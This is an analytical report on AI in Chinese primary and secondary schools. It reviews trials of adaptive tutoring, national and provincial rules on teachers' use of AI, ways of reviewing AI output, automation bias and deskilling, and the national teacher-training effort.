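Few studies of AI in schools provide strong causal evidence, but the number is growing quickly. In March 2026, the Stanford review of AI in schools found 20 such papers. Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated it on 10 November in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review*. They reviewed 868 newly added papers, 201 of which used random assignment or a comparable method. After a language model did the first screening, researchers read 97 papers closely and found 32 with strong causal evidence. This brought the total to 52 of the 1,686 papers in the collection, or about 3 percent.

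One of the 52 tested an adaptive path directly. In a five-month programming course in Taiwan, 770 high school students used the same AI tutor, and only the order of their practice problems differed. For some students the order adapted to their behaviour, and for others it was fixed, from easy to hard. The adaptive order raised scores on a certification exam, taken without AI, by 0.15 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Beginners and students at lower-tier schools gained most.

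This result is more encouraging for item 6 than the rural trial, and it comes from a newer system, a longer course and older students. Greater engagement may explain the gain better than the number or difficulty of the problems. If so, the adaptive order worked by keeping students engaged, and a teacher might achieve some of the same effect in other ways.

The rule for moving on seems to matter as well. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes an experiment on a mathematics platform that randomly varied whether more than 6,000 American middle-school students got AI help and whether they had to show mastery before advancing. As Walker and colleagues summarise it, AI help produced a significant gain on a test of the practised material one week later only for students who had to get three questions in a row right. Without that rule, students could presumably move on before they had understood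 the help.

Some schools, such as those in Zhongguancun, give teachers AI reports on homework. Another American study in the review looked at AI summaries of completion rates, common gaps and students who needed support. When teachers received these summaries, more students started and finished their assignments, but class scores on the assignments didn't improve. Teachers can use such reports to see whom to remind, but students still need someone to teach them the skills they lack.

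In a Turkish trial, secondary teachers given a broad AI tool used it mainly to generate materials, which they accepted with minimal revision. Overall test scores did not change significantly, but students' motivation fell, as did achievement among students of weaker teachers. These results make Jin's habit of reading every plan look sensible, especially for teachers who are less sure of their subject, though they don't prove that careless checking caused the harm.

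Most of the newly added studies took place in colleges, and the full collection can't show whether gains last or whether AI widens the gaps between students. The update also covers only generative AI, so it leaves out older adaptive software like that used in the rural Chinese trial.

Sellers of adaptive software can point to much larger effects in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 such papers on AI in education. All had found positive effects, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Pooling makes an average more precise but doesn't correct flaws in the original studies. For instance, if twenty trials compare an AI tool with no extra practice, pooling them gives a precise estimate of the combined effect of the tool and the extra practice, not the effect of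 the tool alone.

### Labels that stick

Liu Jia, an education professor at Yangzhou University, wants teachers to question AI reports and the ability groups that AI suggests. She told Yang that teachers should ask whether the data describe the student accurately and whether an algorithm's label hides the potential of a child who is still developing.

Defenders of adaptive software can reply that its labels change with every answer, while a teacher's opinion of a pupil may last for years. Knowledge tracing supports this up to a point. With the same values for guessing, slipping and learning as before, a pupil whom the profile marks as weak, with a starting estimate of 10 percent, passes 95 percent after four correct answers in a row. A pupil who starts at 70 percent gets there after two. In this case, the weak label adds only two exercises per skill.

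The software updates its estimate of a skill only when the pupil answers a question on it. If a pupil's plan contains only consolidation tasks, the software gets no evidence about harder work, and a low estimate stays low however well she does. Schools can prevent this fairly easily by giving everyone an occasional question from the level above. Jin's tests do this automatically, since the whole class sits the same paper.

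A file that follows a child to a new school could spare the new teacher weeks of guessing, but it could also carry over bad results from a year the child has since recovered from. Beyond what data law already requires, the agencies set no date for deleting old results and give families no way to correct a profile. In item 8, they also call for AI tools to evaluate students throughout their learning. If those evaluations draw on records meant for choosing exercises, students will have reason to avoid any task they might get wrong.

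### More exercises, fewer shared problems

Adaptive software could easily lead to more drilling for examinations. Developers have a reason to fill it with short, exam-style questions, because the software needs answers it can mark and each one makes its estimate of the student more certain. The agencies recognise this danger in item 16, which lists 应试内卷 among the problems to prevent, alongside fraud and leaks of private information. CSET translates the term as exam-oriented "rat races", meaning competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead.

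The same software can also cut drilling. A pupil who has passed 95 percent after three questions could skip the other 17 on a sheet of 20. The school may give her 17 harder questions instead, in which case she may not finish any sooner. The limits on written homework offer some protection in the compulsory years, but Item 16 sets no rule of its own, such as a cap on the number of tasks an app may set.

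Personalised practice can closely resemble exam preparation. In spring 2026, Chen and colleagues studied 880 ninth-graders at eight rural middle schools in the weeks before the zhongkao (*Learning with Machines*, 2026). They randomly assigned about 410 to two-hour sessions with Doubao, a Chinese AI chatbot, during evening self-study. Each session consisted of a short test, practice that adapted to the student's performance, and another test. The other students studied on their own as usual, with a teacher in the room.

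Since both groups would have spent the evening studying anyway, the sessions didn't have to lengthen the day. The main outcome is the zhongkao score, and the trial is large enough to detect an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers also planned to measure exam stress and symptoms of depression, which could show whether higher scores come with worse mental health. They had published no results when they registered the trial in July, after the sessions had ended. Even a clear gain wouldn't show that adaptation caused it, because the AI group also had a fixed routine, research staff present and small gifts for finishing.

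Individual tasks also leave a class with less to discuss. When Jin went through a whole paper, a student who had got question 8 right still heard why a classmate had got it wrong. That could help both of them, because students sometimes get the right answer despite having the same misunderstanding. With 45 separate plans, every student may be working on a different question from their neighbours. None of these trials measured what students lose as a result.

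Schools can avoid much of the loss by keeping lessons common and setting individual tasks for homework, though this gives up some of the personalisation. A teacher can also set tasks of different difficulty on the same problem. With 3(x − 2) = 12, some pupils could solve the equation, others could explain why 14/3 is wrong, and the fastest could write another equation where the same mistake is easy to make. This takes more preparation than three worksheets, but an AI system could help.

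### Rural schools

In item 6, the agencies want intelligent technology in rural schools and in the central and western regions, to make education better and more equal. Rural schools have disadvantages that equipment alone cannot make up for. Leo He, a Hoover Institution research fellow who did charity work in rural China, said in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* that designated elite schools draw talented students away from the surrounding areas and resources go with them.

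Adaptive paths also need more equipment than the other practices, because each pupil needs a device. Ability groups need only paper, and a school with one grading machine can print an individual list for each pupil. Even in Chen and colleagues' trial, the number of tablets the project could afford limited how many students could take part. In a class of 50 with two tablets for each group, pupils would have to take turns, and either the software would mix up their answers or most of them would be left waiting.

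The argument for trying adaptive software anyway is that weaker schools have the most to gain, because city pupils who get stuck can more easily find a good teacher or tutor. The larger gains at lower-tier schools in Taiwan fit this argument, but in the rural Chinese trial pupils at every starting level gained nothing. A county that buys adaptive software for its primary schools would be going against the most relevant evidence, unless the product does much more than choose exercises.

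China has helped rural students with technology before, by giving them all the same lessons. *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development* (Bianchi, Lu and Song, 2021) examines a government programme that used satellite internet to connect more than 100 million rural students with the country's best teachers. Students exposed to it did better at school and later at work, and the effects lasted at least ten years. The programme was not a randomised trial, and a good recorded lesson probably adds less now that every school is online. Still, a poor county choosing between tablets for individual practice and better shared lessons has stronger evidence for the lessons.

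## What stays with the teacher

Teachers will sometimes disagree with the results these tools give. Software may send a pupil back to easier exercises when his teacher thinks he is ready for harder ones, or give 28 points to a composition that she would give 37. In item 7, the agencies write of assisting and supporting teachers, but they don't say who decides in such cases. Other documents do, but few of them are binding.

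### When the teacher and the system disagree

Two expert committees under the education ministry wrote guides before the plan came out. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (May 2025) addresses everyone from pupils to software companies. Its committee wrote that teachers "shall not use GenAI as a substitute for teaching" and wanted schools to stop using AI output directly as the conclusion of an assessment.

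The guide to teachers' use of generative AI followed in November 2025, with 30 examples of how to use it and 18 of where to be careful. It allows generative AI only as an "auxiliary tool" (辅助工具). Teachers must lead the work on values, moral education, emotional development and psychological support, and may not hand it over to technology (不得交由技术替代). A teacher may have AI collect news stories for a discussion of honesty, but she has to check that they are true and run the discussion herself.

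On paper, the teacher's mark always overrides the software's, so the composition gets 37. The committees didn't address what happens when a head teacher trusts the software's marks. If the teacher's marks are always nine points higher, he may ask her to explain the gap, and she may find it easier to mark lower.

The rule on assessment may protect teachers as well as pupils, because the same passage of the school guide covers feedback on teachers' lessons. 环球网, a Chinese news website, describes a primary school in Chengdu that keeps "digital portraits" of its more than 80 teachers. One AI report listed managing moral education as a young teacher's weakness and recommended a workshop. Under the guide, the school can treat the report as a suggestion but shouldn't copy it into her appraisal.

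Provinces and districts have added their own rules. Shandong's education department makes teachers responsible for lesson design and forbids AI to "directly replace" (直接替代) preparation and teaching. After several provinces issued such rules, some social media accounts claimed that teachers could no longer use AI to prepare lessons. In *网传“禁止教师用AI备课”？* (2026), the national platform for correcting education rumours replied that AI is a legitimate aid as long as teachers keep responsibility for designing their teaching. This condition doesn't ensure that teachers review AI-written plans, since a teacher who approves a plan without reading it is still responsible for it.

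| Rule | Issued by | Main demand | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| School guide, 2025 | Ministry's committee on basic education | No AI as a substitute for teaching | Expert guidance |
| Teacher guide, 2025 | Ministry's committee on the teaching workforce | No direct use without review (严禁未经审查直接使用) | Expert guidance |
| Item 16 of the plan, 2026 | Five central agencies | Stronger control of AI products entering schools | Instruction to lower offices and schools |
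| Shandong's rules | Provincial education department | The teacher is responsible for lesson design | Instruction to the province's schools |
| Personal Information Protection Law | National legislature | Sensitive data only for a specific purpose and when truly necessary | Law |

The teacher guide uses 严禁 ("strictly forbidden") several times, but it contains no penalties, and an expert committee can't discipline a teacher. The committee does ask schools to write its requirements into their own regulations. Once a school has done so, a teacher who uses a worksheet she hasn't read could be in trouble with her employer.

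The documents also conflict. The school guide prohibits teachers from "directly using AI to answer students' questions", while the five agencies' plan calls for wider use of AI question answering. Perhaps "directly" means teachers may not pass on answers they haven't checked. But the same guide recommends AI "digital teachers" that answer questions in regions short of staff, with people handling complex problems. The plan is newer and comes from a higher level, so most schools will probably follow it.

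Both guides are stricter about young children. The teacher guide in principle bars primary pupils from using generative AI on their own, and requires a teacher or guardian to guide them when they need it. A nine-year-old with an AI tutor at home therefore needs an adult nearby, and a parent who has time for that could often answer the child's questions without the tutor.

### Item 16 and approved lists

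In item 16, the agencies call for a security review of large AI models for education, to make sure their output is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good". They also want security standards for AI applications, with levels of protection that vary by type and risk, and rules for smart devices in schools. They plan technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency procedures for problems that get through.

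These safeguards mostly target harmful content, data leaks and cheating. None of them requires a marking tool to mark correctly. The closest requirement is that applications conform to the "laws of education" (教育规律), a broad phrase for how children learn and develop. A marking tool could protect its data, produce nothing offensive and still misread a 7 as a 1. The system for assessing applications in item 11 could catch such errors if it measures accuracy.

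Liu Jia, the Yangzhou University professor, told 杨 that schools should keep a "whitelist" of generative AI tools, admitting only those that handle data safely and suit teaching. She would let teachers explore freely when they prepare lessons and materials, but wants them to be careful when they use AI to evaluate students or look for mental health problems. AI would supply data, warning signs and suggestions, and the teacher would make the final judgement and act on it.

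The 2025 school guide had already told education departments to maintain a list of approved tools. Liu's limits on what teachers do with those tools go further. Jiang'an, a district of Wuhan, has a similar system that sorts uses rather than products into permitted, cautious and forbidden.

Schools need a list of approved AI products and a list of restricted uses. With only a product list, a teacher can use the same approved chatbot to write a worksheet and to judge whether a child is depressed. She can also paste a pupil's essay into any app on her phone if the school restricts only uses.

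A district is better placed than a school to run the list of products. A village school has nobody to read a privacy policy or test a tool on 200 sheets of handwriting, and it would be wasteful for 40 schools to do this separately. But companies update their models, sometimes without telling users, so the district would have to repeat its tests. A list could also prevent teachers from using tools they have chosen. Teachers at Yijin Primary School in Hangzhou, who chose free general-purpose models over a paid tool, would have to stop using them if their district approved only the paid one.

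### Three ways to review

The teacher guide bans the use of unreviewed content but doesn't specify how much teachers must read. The ban can't require them to read every output, because the guide also recommends automatic marking of closed questions to spare them repetitive work.

A teacher can read everything the system produces, read a random sample, or approve by default, so the output goes out unless she steps in. The physics teacher Jin Wenyang, for example, generates individual study plans after a test. Suppose a class gets 45 plans, three of them are wrong, and the teacher recognises every wrong plan she reads.

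| Way of reviewing | Plans she reads | Wrong plans she finds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan | 45 | 3 |
| Nine at random | 9 | 0.6 |
| Nine at random, then the rest if any of the nine is wrong | about 27 on average | about 1.5 |
| Approval by default | 0 | 0 |

With nine plans, she has about a 50 percent chance of seeing at least one of the three. Sampling works much better for faults that affect everybody. If the system has the wrong answer to question 6, that error could appear in almost any plan she reads. She can use a sample to check whether the tool is working properly, but it does little for an individual student whose plan is wrong.

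A teacher can reasonably check only a sample of daily vocabulary marks, because pupils can query them the next morning. The teacher should read everything that stays on a record or could hurt someone, such as end-of-term comments, composition marks and warnings about a pupil's state of mind. Approval by default suits very little, perhaps drills where pupils can check the answer in their own textbook.

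The teacher guide requires several people to review sensitive or risky content. If two teachers each catch 80 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss 4 percent. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a plausible but invented legal case that fools one teacher will often fool her colleague too.

### Does review catch mistakes?

All of this assumes that a teacher who reads an error will notice it. People tend to accept a machine's advice even when they could tell it is wrong, which psychologists call "automation bias".

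In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to about 46 percent. The radiologists had looked at every scan, so requiring them to review each one would not have helped much.

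Teachers may do better, because they know their pupils and a wrong sum is easier to spot than a faint shadow. They may do worse with compositions, which have no correct mark to check against. A teacher who sees a mark of 28 before she starts reading may look for reasons to give the same mark. She can avoid this by writing down her own mark first.

The evidence from teaching is less direct. Tutors in the British LearnLM trial sent most of the model's messages unchanged. This could mean that the messages were good or that the tutors had stopped reading closely, but they later found few factual errors, which suggests the messages were good. Students of weaker teachers were harmed in the Turkish trial of a broad AI tool. This fits the results for inexperienced radiologists, but the harm may have had other causes.

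A school could easily test how well its teachers check machine marking. With their agreement, it could put ten deliberate mistakes into a batch of machine-marked homework and count how many the teachers find before the sheets go back to pupils. If they find nine, the school can rely on them for that kind of work. If they find only four, more careful instructions probably won't be enough, and the school should change the tool or have teachers mark the work before they see the machine's result.

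### Yang Yong's argument

Review also gets worse if teachers lose the knowledge they need for it. Yang Yong, the primary teacher in Chongqing, argues that AI marking could have this effect. His argument is about compositions and has five steps:

1. Judging a composition takes more than finding errors. A plain sentence may contain a child's own close observation, and a muddled paragraph may be an attempt at an idea that isn't ready yet.
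2. Teachers develop this judgement, and keep it, by reading many compositions closely and writing comments on them.
3. AI marking favours what it can measure against a standard, so its reports leave out much of what the teacher would have noticed.
4. A teacher who relies on those reports, and only forwards them or checks them briefly, stops reading closely.
5. She therefore gradually loses the ability to recognise a pupil's strengths and to work out where his thinking goes wrong.

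He adds that marking helps teachers study their own lessons. If half the class makes the same grammar mistake, the teacher learns that she taught it badly. If most compositions lack substance, the pupils may have read too little. He also predicts that pupils will write for the machine, using stock sentences and ornate words, so even an attentive teacher would learn less from their work.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, and Yang Yong gives no data for it. It is plausible, since people generally get better at judging things by judging many of them and seeing the results. But it isn't clear how many compositions a teacher needs to read. Someone who has read 10,000 may lose little by reading half as many from now on, while a first-year teacher may lose more because she has read so few.

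A class report could also support part of what he wants to preserve. It shows a shared grammar mistake faster and more reliably than a tired teacher can recall it after reading 45 pages. But it is a poor substitute for noticing that a normally cheerful child has written three sad stories in a row.

The fourth step depends on how a school uses the tool. Huang Jiajia, the Hangzhou teacher who kept a pupil's deliberate repetition against the system's advice, was clearly still reading closely. Yang Yong would probably approve, because he accepts AI for spelling, basic grammar and statistics but objects when it takes over judging ideas, feelings and originality.

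The same reasoning applies to planning. A teacher designing a lesson has to predict where pupils will get stuck, and she finds out the next day whether she was right. If AI makes the prediction, she gets less practice at predicting. Zhao Yong, head of Beijing Hongzhi High School, calls this "outsourcing thinking" (思维外包) in *AI时代，老师为何不可替代* (吴, 2026) and warns against letting AI take over the creative part of lesson design. Liu found in her fieldwork that many teachers share this worry.

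The problem is greatest for new teachers. They were among those who saved the most time in the trial of Aila in England, and they also have the most to learn from doing the work that the tool does for them. Yang Yong wants student teachers to practise marking on paper so that they don't depend on AI from their first day.

### Draft first, keep some work, hand over the rest

Jin recommends that teachers make their own outline before they ask AI for anything, and Zhang Weichun wants students to work in the same order. Dou Wentao, who teaches morality and law at Beijing National Day School, found a practical reason for this. When he had groups of seventh-graders design study trips with AI, several presented almost the same trip. He told China Education Daily that the designs became much more varied after he required students to draw a mind map and a rough plan first. He thinks AI output becomes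 more uniform when people put in less of their own thinking.

A teacher who drafts an outline before using AI still practises the prediction that Yang Yong cares about, and she can see where the AI's plan differs from hers. But she saves less time. If AI would have cut an hour's preparation to 30 minutes and her outline takes 20, she saves only about 10 minutes.

Jin also suggests that teachers keep some work free of AI, such as writing on the board by hand, setting test questions and writing their own reflections after a lesson. He considers it a warning sign if a teacher can no longer plan a lesson or set a test without AI. A class that writes a composition every two weeks produces ten sets in a 20-week term. If the teacher marks two of them entirely by hand, she keeps 80 percent of the time that AI marking saves and can check twice a term whether marking has become harder for her. However,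 a school that counts how often teachers use AI would record those two sets as a failure to use it.

Zhang would hand over to AI work that is procedural and repeatable, and whose errors are visible at a glance. His examples include searching for materials, writing variations of an exercise, a first round of marking, sorting data on what pupils have mastered, and transcribing recordings. Handing over only this kind of work limits the damage when a teacher's attention slips. It also resembles the finding in Pakistan that teachers delegate what they can check against an outside standard.

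Some of Zhang's examples don't meet his own test. A teacher sees immediately that a generated exercise has no solution, but she can't see from a class report that the scanner misread a pupil's handwriting. She also can't tell from search results whether the search missed the best source. Sorting data and searching may still be worth handing over to AI because mistakes there usually do little harm, which is not the reason Zhang gives.

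Other teachers reply that AI can build skill. Wang Linhao, who teaches Chinese at a primary school in Zhoukou, Henan, wanted to apply a new official guideline on "learning by doing" in science to a fourth-grade text about watching the tidal bore on the Qiantang River. He asked an AI agent to explain the guideline to him as a beginner, then gave it his materials. The agent identified the text as a descriptive essay and didn't force an experiment onto it. It suggested building the lesson around why the bore is so spectacular, which led on to tides and the moon.

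Wang says having to accept or reject each suggestion trained his judgement. He also told the newspaper that teachers who can't judge an AI's lesson design can hardly claim to have co-created it. His account is as much support for Yang Yong's view as a reply to it, because Wang could benefit from the agent only by using skills he already had.

### What is known about lost skill

Teachers' fear of losing skill isn't evidence that they are losing it. Medicine again has more direct results. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of these patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

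That is a large drop for experienced specialists. But the researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of it. Looking for growths on a screen is also a narrow task that requires constant attention, while a teacher who stops marking spelling still talks to her pupils and watches them work. Yang Yong's claim is therefore a reasonable warning, but the effect on teachers could be anything from trivial to serious.

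A district could test whether AI marking weakens teachers' own marking skill. Before some of its schools start using AI marking, teachers there and in similar schools that won't use it could mark the same 30 old compositions and write down what each pupil should work on next. A year later, both groups would repeat the exercise with 30 other compositions, without AI. Experienced markers would rate the advice from both years without knowing who wrote it. If the AI group's ratings fall and the other group's stay the same, the tool has probably weakened teachers' skill. The test would take each teacher perhaps two hours a year.

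### Standards and the qualification exam

The agencies respond to both over-reliance and lack of confidence mainly by calling for better teacher preparation. In item 5, they call for a standard for teachers' AI literacy, training for all teachers, and tests of their competence in realistic situations. They also plan to make AI part of the examination and certification of new teachers. Item 5 sets no separate deadlines for these measures. In early November, 杨 still described the standard and the exam change as measures the plan had called for, and gave no date for either.

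Zhejiang's education department issued trial AI literacy frameworks in August 2025, ahead of the national standard, with one for school teachers and one for university teachers. It based the school version on teachers' main work situations and drew on a UNESCO framework. According to the rumour-correcting platform, places such as Shaanxi, Gansu, Guizhou and Chongqing have added AI literacy to teacher training or to the criteria for professional titles, which affect teachers' careers and pay.

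The ministry has finished a national AI literacy framework for pupils, *中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）*, dated 17 November 2026. It has 12 indicators for values, knowledge, skills and thinking, with separate expectations for primary, lower secondary and upper secondary school. Its core idea is human leadership in human-machine cooperation (人机协同中的人类主导). In the covering notice, the ministry also told localities to include AI literacy in teachers' initial and later training, though the framework is not the teacher standard from item 5.

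What the qualification exam tests will matter more than whether it mentions AI. Questions about what "large model" means would be easy to write and to cram for. In Wu's article, Wang Shuaiguo, who directs Tsinghua University's online education centre, proposes that teachers separately assess whether students can understand and judge without AI and whether they can question and correct its output when they have it. Examiners could test future teachers the same way. For example, a candidate could first plan a short lesson on fractions without AI, then find three hidden mistakes in an AI-generated plan.

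### Training every teacher

Training has moved faster. *人工智能赋能教师发展现场会举行* (2026) reports that the ministry held a national meeting on AI and teachers' development in Beijing on 10 October 2026, and that the education minister, Huai Jinpeng, attended. At the meeting, the ministry launched the training for all teachers, about five weeks after announcing it, and an upgraded teacher development centre on the national platform.

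The centre's AI literacy area has courses, tools and study groups for teachers. Zhang describes three sets of courses, on basic ideas, on ethics and safety, and on practical skills such as writing instructions for a model. At the meeting, teachers, school heads and local education directors gave the first session, which showed how to use AI before, during and after class, the same structure as item 7. *教育部：教师发展中心全新上线* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, summarises the intended progression as learning AI, using it and then creating with it.

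Under the ministry's plan, the national teacher training programme gives model courses, and provinces, cities, counties and schools train everyone else. A separate scheme is to find 10,000 "AI literacy pioneers" to help their colleagues. China has roughly 18 million teachers, or about 1,800 for each pioneer.

Two months after the launch, "full coverage" of teacher training is still mainly a goal. CCTV's report gives no deadline and no count of teachers trained. Shanghai's Fengxian district has reached full coverage, but coverage measures attendance, and a teacher can finish a course on writing prompts without getting better at noticing wrong answers. Yang Yong wants in-service training to include close reading and the assessment of writing as well as software.

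Some training does deal with judgement. In April 2026, a local education office posted *护AI案例征集指南*, a call for teaching cases in which teachers explain one of the teacher guide's 18 examples in a video of at most eight minutes. They have to compare proper with improper use and show how to avoid risks such as bias or over-reliance. They may use only Chinese AI platforms.

Teachers in Ge Liya's courses often ask whether using AI three times in one lesson is too much. Instead of giving a number, Ge, who heads the information centre of a district education bureau in Xingtai, Hebei, has them close their eyes, go through the lesson in their minds and look for the point where pupils struggle. An art teacher said her pupils couldn't put into words what makes a painting beautiful, and suggested that AI could play Leonardo da Vinci and discuss the picture with them. Ge asked what might go wrong, and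 the teacher realised that AI might describe the painting for the pupils. Ge then suggested that the pupils describe a painting, let AI generate a picture from their words, and keep improving the description until the picture became more expressive.
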